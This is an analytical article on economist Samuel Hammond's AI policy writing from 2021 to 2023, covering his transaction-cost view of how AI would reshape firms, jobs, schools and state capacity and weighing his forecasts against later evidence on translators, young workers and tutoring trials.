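# Samuel Hammond's AI policy writing at the Niskanen Center, 2021 to 2023

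## Hammond's post at Niskanen and the AI writing of those years

Samuel Hammond is an economist who works on AI policy in Washington. From about 2016 until early 2023 he worked at the Niskanen Center, a think tank there, mostly on child benefits and other social insurance. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Hammond had written two essays on what AI would do to companies, schools and governments. In spring 2023 he moved to another think tank, the Lincoln Network, where AI was part of his job. Writing in Politico that May, he called for a federal "Manhattan Project" for AI safety.

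Hammond produced little on AI during his years at Niskanen. He wrote two newsletter essays, gave one long podcast interview and contributed to a 2018 policy guide with four authors. The federal proposal came after he left.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. The first definition is about effects and the second about ability, so a system well short of AGI might still transform an economy if it were cheap and widely used. *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. For example, a benefit passed by a legislature reaches people only if some agency can find them, check their claims and pay them on time.

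### The Niskanen Center and Hammond's work there

The Niskanen Center began on the libertarian right and still called itself libertarian in 2016, but it gradually moved away from that position. In the Niskanen Center's *Conspectus* (2019), the staff described themselves as globalists who shared progressives' wish to reduce inequality and conservatives' belief in free markets, and who still had libertarians' doubts about technocratic elites. Ball (2023), in *The most interesting think tank in American politics*, a profile for TIME, found a former Bernie Sanders campaign worker in the same office as a former employee of the libertarian Cato Institute. Many of the proposals Ball described pursue a goal important to one party by means the other might accept, such as making health care cheaper by repealing rules that limit the supply of doctors.

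Hammond joined the Niskanen Center in about June 2016, going by C-SPAN's *Samuel Hammond* page. According to the center's own *Samuel Hammond* page, he had degrees in economics from Saint Mary's, Carleton and George Mason universities, and had worked for the Canadian government on rural development. At Niskanen he worked mainly on poverty and welfare, but an early biography, Brink News' *Samuel Hammond*, also lists him as co-author of a paper on bringing back supersonic passenger flight. By late 2018 he was director of poverty and welfare policy, and by the time of the AI essays he was director of social policy.

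Hammond made his name with work on cash payments to parents. In early 2021 he and a co-author published *The Conservative Case for a Child Allowance*, with a large pink fetus on the cover. They argued that regular payments would strengthen families and marriage, reduce abortions and lessen dependence on the state. Ball wrote that versions of the policy went into Donald Trump's 2017 tax law and Joe Biden's 2021 American Rescue Plan, and that observers credited the 2021 version with cutting child poverty nearly in half before it expired. This is decent evidence that the idea had support in both parties, but weaker evidence of Hammond's own influence, and the 2021 pamphlet can't have shaped the 2017 law.

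### From benefits to institutions

Hammond specialized in child benefits, and his later writing about AI and the fate of the state drew on a view he already held about institutions.

Hammond worked on what he and his colleagues called a free-market welfare state. On this view, social insurance and open markets support each other, because people who know that losing a job won't ruin them have less reason to resist competition and new technology. He and Brink Lindsey, a colleague at the Niskanen Center, set out a programme of this kind in the paper *Faster Growth, Fairer Growth*. When the two discussed it on a podcast, which the centre posted as *A plan for faster, fairer economic growth*, the host introduced the conversation as partly about a shared drift away from libertarianism.

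In an interview published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University, Hammond explained the reasoning behind the programme. He said growth had slowed and inequality had risen because markets and the machinery of government had both decayed. He thought policymakers could repair both without trading one against the other, since growth and equality both depend on "the quality of our institutions". This is a strong claim, since some policies do increase equality but slow growth, and it is convenient for a think tank that wants allies on both sides. But it explains why, when something went wrong, Hammond looked at how organisations and rules worked before he looked at how much money the organisations had.

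*Cost Disease Socialism*, a study he wrote with Daniel Takash in September 2021, is an example of this habit. It is about the rising price of health care, housing, education and childcare. Spending more doesn't fix the problem, because governments subsidise these purchases while other rules restrict the supply. Much of the subsidy therefore goes into higher prices, and the public budget grows without a matching gain in services. That December, Hammond and Elaine Maag published a study of how the United States administers child benefits, a basic question of state capacity.

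The whole centre was moving in the same direction. When it introduced its paper *The Center Can Hold*, the Niskanen Center argued that government could regain the public's trust only by solving real problems. Someone who knew this work well would naturally ask how a new technology affects the organisations around it.

### What the centre had already published on AI

Niskanen had a position on AI long before ChatGPT, developed mostly by Ryan Hagemann, the centre's technology analyst. In 2016 the White House science office asked for views on AI. Hagemann replied on 22 July with *Public Interest Comment* (Hagemann 2016), which ran to under 2,000 words, and the centre posted a summary the same day.

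Hagemann used the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which one can quantify, and uncertainty, which one can't. Since nobody could quantify the danger of a runaway AI, Hagemann argued, officials should not speak as if the danger were known. Hagemann also thought alarmed talk would do harm by bringing on early regulation and scaring off private investment. Hagemann therefore advised officials to keep their language measured and to leave AI alone until the prospect of harm became realistic enough to justify stepping in. Hagemann distinguished AGI from the narrow systems then in use, such as search engines and Siri, and judged AGI unlikely in the near term.

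The problem with this advice is its test for when to act. A harm without precedent has no track record from which to calculate a probability, so regulators who wait for a quantified risk may well wait until the harm has happened. But the advice was conditional, so a person could accept all of it in 2016 and support intervention later, once the systems had changed.

Hagemann's comment came close to Hammond's own field when it discussed jobs, since it applied the idea of the free-market welfare state to automation. It accepted that AI would destroy some low-skilled work, and recommended unemployment insurance, retraining and other public help so that the disruption could go ahead without ruining the people who lost their jobs.

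In November 2016, Hagemann (2016), in *2017 Policy Priorities*, urged Congress and the incoming administration to prioritize AI, robotics and automation. The Niskanen Center's *Ryan Hagemann* page also has posts from 2018 on AI in medicine and on a national AI strategy.

A much longer document with Hammond's name on it followed in November 2018. In *The Policymaker's Guide to Emerging Technologies*, Hagemann, Majkut and colleagues (2018) covered topics from gene therapy to commercial space and gave the last of four parts to AI. They called AI a "nexus technology", meaning that advances in it feed advances in many other fields. (Economists usually use the term *general-purpose technology* for one that changes many industries at once, as electricity did.) They argued that because so much else would depend on AI, policymakers should be especially wary of broad rules for it. They preferred "soft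 law", meaning guidance, voluntary standards and industry self-regulation, to statutes and binding rules.

The applications they had in mind were modest by later standards. One chapter was on online advertising, where they wanted no AI-specific rules. They cited an estimate that automated auctions already handled about 80 percent of American spending on display ads. Another chapter was on medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration was trying out a scheme to vet the companies that make medical software instead of reviewing each product. Hagemann and colleagues complained that the draft scheme contained almost nothing on AI, although the agency had presented it as the route to approval for AI devices. A third chapter covered accountability for algorithmic decisions.

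In the guide, they wrote bluntly that "AI does not pose an existential threat to civilization." The 2016 comment had left that question open, at least formally. They also considered forecasts of mass unemployment from robots a similar exaggeration, though a less flashy one.

In 2018 Hammond put his name to a guide that dismissed existential risk from AI, and in 2023 he asked for a federal project on AI safety. This is probably less of a reversal than it looks. The guide's title page lists four authors without dividing the chapters among them, and the centre's web page for it credits only Hagemann. The AI part also reads like a longer version of the 2016 comment, with the same remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy, the same *Terminator* comparison and the same call for regulatory restraint. Hammond more likely contributed elsewhere, perhaps to the chapter on supersonic flight. He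 was apparently willing to sign the guide's claims about AI in 2018, but it is poor evidence of what he himself had worked out on the subject.

### The essays of December 2022 and the move

| Date | Event | Hammond's employer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Niskanen Center |
| 6 December 2022 | "Before the flood", on whether AI strengthens or weakens the state | Niskanen Center |
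| Apparently later in December 2022 | "How to profit off AI", on how cheaper intelligence would change firms, jobs and schools | Niskanen Center |
| Between December 2022 and April 2023 | Three-hour interview on the podcast From the New World | Niskanen Center |
| Between 7 March and 18 April 2023 | Hammond joins the Lincoln Network as senior economist | Lincoln Network |
| 25 April 2023 | The Lincoln Network becomes the Foundation for American Innovation | Foundation for American Innovation |
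| 8 May 2023 | Politico essay proposing a federal AI safety project | Foundation for American Innovation |

Both essays appeared on Second Best, Hammond's newsletter on the platform Substack. *Before the flood* (Hammond, 2022) drew a quick response from Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, who wrote on 10 December that it was good but didn't go far enough. He argued that a four-year election cycle is too slow to react to advances that come daily. "How to profit off AI" is harder to date. It came second, since it opens by calling the previous AI post "a bit of a downer". Its examples fit December 2022, and Hammond looks forward in it to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

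The interview, From the New World's *Samuel Hammond*, lasts three hours and nine minutes and covers religion, bureaucracy, industrial policy and Canada as well as AI. The host linked to both essays, so the interview came after them. The host also introduced Hammond as Niskanen's director of social policy, so if that job title was current, the interview came before his move.

The two essays seem best treated as the private writing of a Niskanen employee rather than as the centre's work. The centre's page for Hammond lists 20 items from August 2021 to September 2022, and none has AI in its title. About half are on the child tax credit or child poverty. The closest to innovation policy is a September 2022 opinion piece, written with Gabriela Rodriguez, on the federal programme for innovative small businesses. No AI paper by Hammond alone has turned up on the centre's site.

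The exact day of the move is unknown, but other dates narrow it to about six weeks. Ball's profile, published in TIME on 7 March 2023, describes Hammond at a desk in the Niskanen office. The Lincoln Network's undated announcement of the new job, *Lincoln Welcomes Samuel Hammond as Senior Economist*, quotes that profile as recent. Hammond already had the title of senior economist by 18 April, when Hammond and Swarztrauber (2023), in *Is AI Moving Too Fast?*, talked about AI on the Lincoln Network's podcast. The episode notes also link to a third AI essay, "Polluting the agentic commons", about what happens when chat agents go viral. Its date is too uncertain to show which job Hammond held when writing it.

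The Lincoln Network said that in his new post Hammond would work on state capacity, science and innovation policy, and the effects of AI and other disruptive technologies on American institutions. At Niskanen he had worked on that last question on the side. Lincoln was a natural place to pursue it, since it had started in 2014 by hosting events to bring Washington and Silicon Valley together. Its leaders explained its change of name in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (Graves and Johnson, 2023). They wrote that the organisation had outgrown the word "network" and now had teams for policy research and for building technical products, but that its mission stayed the same.

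More AI writing followed quickly. On 21 May, the Foundation for American Innovation posted the opening of *Common Sense on AI* (2023), an essay on the dispute over a proposed six-month pause in training large models. The full essay ran in the journal American Affairs, whose *Samuel Hammond* page also lists "Cost Disease Socialism", from the Niskanen years, and a later piece on the scramble for computing power.

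By August 2026 Hammond was director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, according to its page *Samuel Hammond* (2026), and his recent articles covered subjects such as AI consciousness and Chinese industrial policy for AI. He also remained a senior fellow at Niskanen, so a byline that mentions the centre doesn't prove that a text dates from his years on its staff.

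## How cheaper intelligence would reorganise firms, jobs and schools

In "How to profit off AI", Hammond gave readers loose financial advice to buy index funds, own some land and think about starting a company. The advice draws on a theory of why organisations exist, and much of what he expected AI to do to firms, jobs and schools follows from that theory.

### Why firms exist, and what AI changes

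In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because using a market has costs. If prices can direct workers and materials to where they are most useful, a manufacturer could in principle buy every hour of work and every half-finished part on the open market. But it would have to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces those contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow instructions, within limits, in return for pay. Management has costs too. As a firm takes on more activities, its managers organise the extra ones less well and make more mistakes. The firm therefore grows until bringing one more transaction inside would cost as much as leaving it to the market.

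Economists now use *transaction costs* to mean all the costs of an exchange beyond the price, such as searching, bargaining, checking and enforcing. Hammond used the term very broadly, to include travel and language barriers.

Hammond thought AI was heading towards a machine that could map any input to any output, such as an English sentence to a Czech one, a photograph of a retina to the patient's sex, or a plain request to working code. Much of the cost of dealing with other people comes from translating, judging and checking information, so such a machine would make many dealings cheaper.

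Hammond wrote that with no transaction costs, everyone would work as a one-person company, but that this never happens. When one cost falls, others become the obstacle, and new organisations form to save on those, so he didn't conclude that firms would dissolve. His example was Stripe Atlas, a service that makes it much easier to incorporate a business. Thousands of people can start small firms with it, but only because a central team of engineers built it.

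Hammond's most detailed example is taxis. Getting one used to mean phoning a dispatcher, not knowing when or whether the car would come, explaining the route, haggling over the tip and running some risk of a scam. Smartphones let Uber and Lyft remove most of these problems at once. This created a new kind of organisation, a platform that matches drivers with riders, and Hammond expected self-driving cars to change the structure of the market again. Anyone who had judged the mobile phone by its effect on landlines would have missed all this. He thought most people were making the same mistake about AI, by imagining one change and assuming the rest of the economy would stay the same.

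His list of costs leaves out the one that mattered most to drivers, which was learning their way around. According to *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, New York once made cab drivers pass a geography test. Turn-by-turn directions let people without that knowledge compete, which was good for passengers but bad for drivers who had spent years acquiring it.

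The student essay is a simpler case. A teacher who sets a term paper as homework relies on it being hard to fake. ChatGPT made it possible to produce a passable essay with almost no effort, and made it much harder to verify where an essay came from. Hammond expected teachers to change how they assess students, and thought universities might have to change their whole structure. The first prediction is about as firm as any the theory yields, because a take-home essay can't prove ability once anyone can produce one so easily. The theory is much less useful for predicting what comes next, because supervised exams, oral exams and software that records students as they write would all make checking easier but would lead to quite different universities.

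### Three questions about a job

Hammond suggested asking of any service job whether AI substitutes for human labour or complements it, whether the work can be divided into distinct tasks, and whether the markets for better and worse versions of the service interact.

Bank tellers illustrate the first two questions. Cash machines took over one menial part of the job, but banks responded by opening new branches, and the number of tellers rose because people were still better at other tasks, such as helping a customer apply for a credit card. The machines did some of the tellers' work but still complemented them. Hammond added that AI and online banking would probably substitute for tellers from then on. That is sensible, but it means the answer to his first question can change for the same job within a few decades, and the theory doesn't predict when.

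Hammond wrote that AI tools had already "decimated" the market for human translation. He argued that Google Translate was good enough for the many simple jobs that had kept the industry going, though he didn't think software had overtaken classicists at translating Homer. The simple work had been cross-subsidising the difficult work, so losing it also hurts the linked market for expert translation, even where no machine can do the expert's job.

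### What happened to translators

"Decimated" was the wrong word for translators' employment in 2022. According to official figures cited in Understanding AI, the number of American translators and interpreters rose from 58,400 in 2010 to 69,400 in 2021, while their median income fell 8 percent after inflation. Many clients had switched to hybrid services, in which a person corrects a machine's draft for about 60 percent of the price of ordinary translation. Clients used the saving to have more text translated.

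The number of jobs in an occupation can rise even as technology reduces how many are created. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010, and found that translator employment did worse where more people used the app. In an essay on the study, Frey estimated that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. That is a lot for an occupation that had about 78,300 jobs in 2023, according to the trade publication Slator. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations. Hammond had warned about this kind of indirect effect, which can't be seen by looking at translators alone.

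Conditions for translators have worsened since ChatGPT appeared, though how much depends on the measure. The Financial Times' 2026 newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that their share of American employment is down almost 20 percent from its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. New translation projects on the big online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

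The official count, which includes the self-employed, suggests a milder loss. The national figure on O\*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* page is 75,300 jobs in 2024, lower than in 2023 but higher than in 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 2 percent growth between 2025 and 2035. These counts combine translators with interpreters, who work in places like courtrooms and hospitals and have probably been less affected by software that translates text. So the loss in written translation is likely larger than the official count suggests.

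Hammond's point about linked markets implies that damage at the cheap end of the translation market will spread upwards. The cheap end has shrunk. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites research in which Google Translate reduced transactions for regular translations on freelance sites by 13 to 20 percent. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compares freelancers on an online platform and reports that translators accepted about 9 percent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release. But *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a polarising industry, with lower-value work under threat and technology-related language jobs doing fairly well. This is roughly what one would expect if the markets were only loosely linked.

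On the other hand, agencies have extended the cheap method well into the higher end of the market. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts told the Financial Times that agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half when they switched to machine drafts. A subtitler reported a cut from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. Many experienced translators refuse such work, and less skilled people are taking their place. This looks like the link Hammond had in mind, though it seems to depend more on the agencies' bargaining power than on a lost subsidy. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a similar account, in which clients treat the machine's version as mostly finished and the translator's job shrinks to fixing it.

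The same change exposes a gap in Hammond's question about separable tasks. What happens to pay also depends on which task the machine takes and how many people can do the rest. Software development and translation were both divided into separate tasks, with different results. In software, the machine took over the typing and left experienced developers with design and coordination. In translation, it took over drafting, the creative part, and left people with checking, which is routine but, if anything, more tiring. One translator in Taiwan called thorough checking "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

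### Entry-level knowledge work

Hammond expected AI to affect jobs from call centre work to well-paid professional and managerial roles. He described the app developer of the near future as a supervisor who sorts through the output of an army of AI juniors, who, he joked, wouldn't conspire against the boss on Slack. He didn't discuss what this would mean for human juniors.

The best evidence on young workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month at a fixed set of firms. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their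 peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, so these data do not show mass displacement.

These results show that Hammond's question about substitutes and complements matters a great deal. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified the two kinds of occupation from records of how people were already using Anthropic's model Claude, and a forecaster in December 2022 had no such records.

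AI is probably part of the explanation for the gap, but how large a part is unknown. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the payroll sample. Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

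Fewer jobs opened up for young workers in exposed occupations, while their base pay hardly changed. For translators, much of the harm came through lower pay. Hammond's questions can't be used to predict whether openings or pay will fall.

### Services and schools

Hammond expected services to change first because they had changed so little before. His reasoning drew on Baumol's cost disease, in which rising factory productivity pushes up wages across the economy, so services that still take as many hours of labour as before get steadily more expensive. He noted that Oxford professors have lectured in roughly the same way for over 800 years. A technology that could save labour in such services would earn enormous returns.

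This is slightly at odds with his argument in *Cost Disease Socialism* about rules that restrict supply. If such rules keep new providers out, AI can make a degree or a medical consultation much cheaper to provide without lowering its price.

In education, Hammond imagined a toy bear that talks with infants and an animated tutor that adapts to each child. He argued that teaching each pupil at their own pace works well and that only the cost of human labour prevents it. He cited a trial of Mindspark, an adaptive teaching program in India, as evidence.

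Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019), in *Disrupting Education?*, used a lottery to give some pupils free places in an after-school programme built around the software. After 4.5 months, the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi. Gains of that size would move a pupil in the middle of the range past about 14 percent of pupils in maths and 9 percent in Hindi. These averages include winners who seldom attended. The researchers estimated that attending for 90 days would raise scores by 0.6 standard deviations in maths and 0.39 in Hindi.

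Hammond reported the gains correctly but described the treatment as 90 minutes a day of study using the program. The software filled only 45 of those minutes, and a teaching assistant taught the pupils in small groups for the rest. The trial therefore can't separate the software's effect from that of the group teaching or the extra hours of instruction. Muralidharan and colleagues still had some reason to credit the software with most of the gain, since ordinary after-school group tutoring had produced no gain in a separate trial in Delhi.

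This hurts some of Hammond's claims more than others. He asked whether schools would still need teachers, and answered that the human touch matters but needn't come from someone with many degrees. A grandparent or a personal trainer might do. The Mindspark trial supports using a good program plus an assistant, which is fairly close to what he described. It is not evidence for the bear or the animated tutor, which work with no adult in the room.

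Later trials with language models have had mixed results. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chat window did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam they sat without help. A version that gave hints and held back answers largely removed the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reported a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations from six weeks of after-school sessions with a chatbot in Nigeria. If the tests are comparable, those students learned faster than students using Mindspark, as Hammond had predicted they would with a GPT-4 version, though teachers guided those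 sessions too.

Hammond thought universities might suffer most. He expected many small liberal arts colleges to close and degrees that mainly signal status to lose their appeal. He also said trends already pointed to the closures, so we could learn little about AI from a wave of them.

### Land and other scarce things

His advice on wealth rests on a separate economic argument. If AI makes labour and capital far more productive, the things they produce become cheap, and spending shifts to whatever is still scarce. Hammond named land, energy and the metals in batteries and semiconductors. He expected rents to absorb much of the gain, because the supply of land in expensive areas is fixed. Some property might lose value, though, because parents who pay extra to live near a good state school would stop if AI changed schooling enough.

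The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a scarce thing captures the gains only if people can't easily do without it. City land, for example, could become cheaper if AI let more people work from anywhere. Hammond acknowledged that the benefits might reach people as lower prices rather than as higher asset values. He also warned that the values of individual assets are hard to predict. The picture agency Shutterstock was still worth more than before the pandemic, even though free image generators threatened its business. He gave no dates or amounts. A land boom would support the forecast, but it is hard to say what would count against it.

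### When the theory fits any outcome

Coase himself saw the larger problem. In his main text he expected the telephone to make firms bigger, because managers could organise work over longer distances. In a footnote he added that most inventions change both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. If the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work inside a firm, he wrote, firms would shrink.

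AI can help a company find suppliers and check their work, which favours buying from outside, but it can also help a manager keep track of ten thousand employees, which favours growth. Unless someone measures the two effects separately, either a wave of tiny start-ups or a wave of mergers would confirm the theory. Even the taxi case is ambiguous. A ridesharing platform handles far more trips than any local cab firm, but it has mostly treated its drivers as contractors. Coase defined a firm by the right to direct the people who work in it, so it isn't obvious whether the firm got bigger or smaller.

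Hammond's looser forecasts are also hard to test. He thought AI might increase the number of lawyers, or hold it steady while many more people got legal help, which rules out only a fall in the number. His prediction that starting a company would get easier is easier to test, since one can measure how many people start firms and what it costs them. His examples were Lensa, an app that turned selfies into avatars and had probably earned millions of dollars in a week, and a man who built a generator of news articles 85 days into learning to program.

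The theory generally works best when someone can identify the relevant cost in advance. People could already see the price of a fake essay and of a rough translation in December 2022, and teachers and translators did come under pressure where Hammond said they would. The theory is much worse at predicting what form of organisation emerges afterwards. Hammond knew this was the difficult part and wrote that a forecast needs a theory of which transaction costs will fall and which will rise, but the essay doesn't provide one. Researchers could start with a single industry and measure what firms spend on finding and checking outside suppliers, and on supervising their own staff, before and after they adopt AI.

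## Whether AI strengthens or weakens the state

Hammond reasoned about governments in the same way as firms. If a government exists partly because it saves on transaction costs, a technology that changes those costs should also change how much a government can usefully do. In late 2022 most people who worried about AI were asking instead whether chatbots were biased or made things up, or whether some later system would kill everyone. Hammond agreed that these questions mattered, but he complained that the people asking them held the rest of society fixed, as they did in their economic forecasts.

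### The internet comparison

Hammond opened "Before the flood", his essay of 6 December 2022, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* impressed him as a child. Kurzweil simply extended exponential trends far into the future, and Hammond thought he still got a lot right. Later that month, Hammond summed up the essay's main worry as the neglect of AI's wider effects.

His example was the internet. Around 2000, he wrote, nobody was having "internet safety" discussions about how the internet would soon expose political corruption and help crowds to organise, leading to the Arab Spring uprisings and a crisis of authority in Western democracies. He put this more carefully in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series from his newsletter that his new employer, the Foundation for American Innovation, reposted. There he wrote that people did discuss internet safety in those years,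 but they meant identity theft, cybercrime and the exploitation of children.

"Nobody" was too strong, and some of the evidence against it comes from Hammond. In the same 2023 essay, he recalled the psychologist Timothy Leary telling a Libertarian Party convention in 1977 that a worldwide computer network would make a revolution against the established order possible. He also noted that American foreign policy had long assumed that communications technology would push autocracies towards democracy. So officials expected political effects, but only abroad, and they were wrong about China, which responded to the revolts in Cairo and Tunisia by spending more on internet surveillance. The comparison is good evidence that indirect effects can outweigh direct ones, but it gives less reason to trust anyone's forecasts of those effects, including Hammond's.

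In his reply to Hammond about slow election cycles, Balaji Srinivasan focused more on who would have to respond. He said the political establishment wasn't selected for its skill with numbers, and compared the situation to asking priests to steer a rocket. The argument about slow election cycles is fairly weak, because courts, regulators and central banks all act between elections. It is stronger if those bodies are slow too, and Hammond went on to develop that version.

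### Why central states grew

Hammond thought several centuries of technological change had made it cheaper to govern a large territory from one capital. By the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, central governments were replacing the particular arrangements of guilds, city-states and mutual aid societies with general laws, common standards and national risk pools. A general rule saves transaction costs because people no longer have to negotiate each case. Hammond gave the example of pollution in 2023. A factory could in principle bargain with everyone who breathes its smoke, but it is much cheaper for a government to estimate the damage and tax it.

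He argued that the trend reversed as costs continued to fall. Empires gave up their colonies, unions shrank as companies outsourced work, and talk radio and then the internet weakened the licensed broadcasters.

This account attributes both the rise and the decline of central institutions to falling transaction costs. Different costs may have fallen at different times, but Hammond didn't say which fell when. War and nationalism also explain decolonisation at least as well as falling transaction costs do. Governments in rich countries spend a much larger share of national income than they did in 1960, which is odd if the central state is past its peak.

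There is better evidence that easier monitoring enlarges the state. Hammond cited work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, so Mastrorocco and Teso were able to compare places before and after politicians could monitor distant officials. The bureaucracy grew where monitoring became easier, while the state stayed small and relied on personal trust where monitoring was hard. If the same holds for AI, which makes monitoring very easy, one would expect the state to grow.

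### Mountains or surveillance

In December 2022 Hammond left open whether AI would strengthen or weaken the state. He took his image of an ungovernable society from *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James C. Scott's book about Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia. The mountains there made it hard to build a state and fairly easy for local tribes to band together against distant rulers. Hammond asked whether cryptography, generative AI and other tools of local resistance would put up similar invisible mountains everywhere, or whether the state would win the arms race against its public and install surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

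He also wondered whether better prediction would break up insurance pools. If an insurer can tell who is likely to fall ill, healthy people will leave the pool for cheaper cover. Hammond listed this among the forces that might undo twentieth-century institutions. But it could equally strengthen the state, since a government can hold a pool together by making membership compulsory. He said he didn't know the answers and described himself as "long volatility", a trader's term for a bet on big swings in either direction.

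### "AI and Leviathan"

By the following summer, after his move, Hammond had a forecast. The foundation posted his three essays on 23 August, 28 August and 11 September 2023. *Leviathan* is Thomas Hobbes's word for a state strong enough to keep the peace.

In his first essay, Hammond asked readers to imagine that everyone could suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. He argued that AI is already a little like this because it can identify people by their gait and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. A society might relax its privacy norms, put up thicker walls, or ban the glasses and inspect everybody's eyewear. It can't rely on people agreeing not to wear them, since each person gains by wearing a pair whatever the others do.

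After the attacks of September 2001, Americans responded in three ways at once: they accepted airport searches as normal, fortified the border and passed the Patriot Act. Hammond thought they had overreacted, and cited an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. He expected dangerous misuse of AI to be rare, like terrorism, but a few attackers can be enough to change the rules for everyone. If AI creates such risks everywhere, more shared places may adopt airport-style security.

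In the second essay, Hammond used an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally strong. He expected AI to push the United States out of the corridor by leaving the state too weak, because private organisations adopt AI faster than agencies do and the constitution restrains the government much more than it restrains companies. His example was a near-perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would stop prosecutors from forcing a suspect to take the test, but an employer could run it secretly on a recording of someone's face. There is a law against employers using lie detectors, but Hammond thought nobody could enforce it once such a detector existed.

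The legal argument is weaker than it looks, because governments can buy data that they are not allowed to seize. American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers, including kinds that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the speed of adoption.

The third essay follows this default path to 2040, assuming that the American government barely adapts. Between 2032 and 2035, regulators can't keep track of a booming economy, tax audits collapse because AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so commercial disputes move to private arbitration. Later, neighbourhoods run their own drones and camera networks. By the 2040s, the United States is a failed state apart from scattered self-governing enclaves. Hammond called this informed speculation. Because the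 forecast assumes an inert government, it would no longer apply if Washington made any serious reform, and most of the predicted decline is too far in the future to check now.

Hammond offered ridesharing as a small example that had already happened. He wrote that taxis in New York went from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to private platforms with their own rating systems. But the city's taxi commission also licenses Uber and Lyft drivers, and in 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and adopted a minimum rate of pay for their drivers. The regulator extended its authority to the new market, so the example supports Hammond's point about disruption but not his point about the retreat of the state.

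### The printing press

Hammond assumed that widely available AI would be at least as destabilising as the printing press. In the first essay he linked the press to the English Civil War, which began in 1642. Printing was two centuries old by then, but he said the war came as printed output was taking off. Religious dissenters could now find people who agreed with them, and everyone could see how many of their neighbours held different beliefs.

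Controls on the press failed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that had enforced them. Hammond dated their near-collapse to 1643, but that is when Parliament brought licensing back. The earlier date supports his argument in one way, because it puts the flood of pamphlets before the war. But it also means that a political crisis already under way freed the presses, so cheap print probably made the conflict worse without being its main cause.

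The analogy is also a poor guide to timing, because almost any upheaval could be attributed to printing if the delay can be two centuries. It is no better for predicting whether rulers gain or lose power. France also had printing presses and religious wars, but its monarchy emerged more absolute, while England's became limited. Hammond wrote that the press ultimately drove the consolidation of the nation-state. If AI follows the same course, the fragmentation he foresaw for 2040 would be a stage on the way to stronger central government.

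### Advice to Congress and the 2025 paper

In *White House Policy on AI*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee on 6 December, Hammond (2023) gave the name "Horseless Carriage Fallacy" to a mistake he had complained of a year earlier. The fallacy is to treat the car as a replacement for the carriage and ignore suburbs, motorways and everything else that followed.

Hammond testified that people can overwhelm an agency without misusing anything. An AI agent could soon file and appeal Freedom of Information Act requests automatically. Each request would be lawful, but together they could act like a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers bring down a website by sending it too much traffic. Public comments on regulations could have the same effect. A surge in new drugs could also overwhelm the Food and Drug Administration, which approves around 50 new drug molecules in a typical year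 and could not handle 5,000.

Hammond's remedy was for agencies to adopt AI quickly. About 30 lawyers in one division of the Federal Trade Commission police competition across American health care, partly by reading tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails. A language model could pick out the most suspicious emails for a lawyer to verify, and Hammond was sure that opposing law firms were already doing this. He also suggested approving common AI services once for the whole government. He told Congress that the aim should not be to shrink the bureaucracy as such.

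This mechanism requires only that the time and money needed to make a demand on government fall faster than the time and money needed to answer it, which one can check agency by agency. It doesn't depend on AGI or on any dispute about the printing press.

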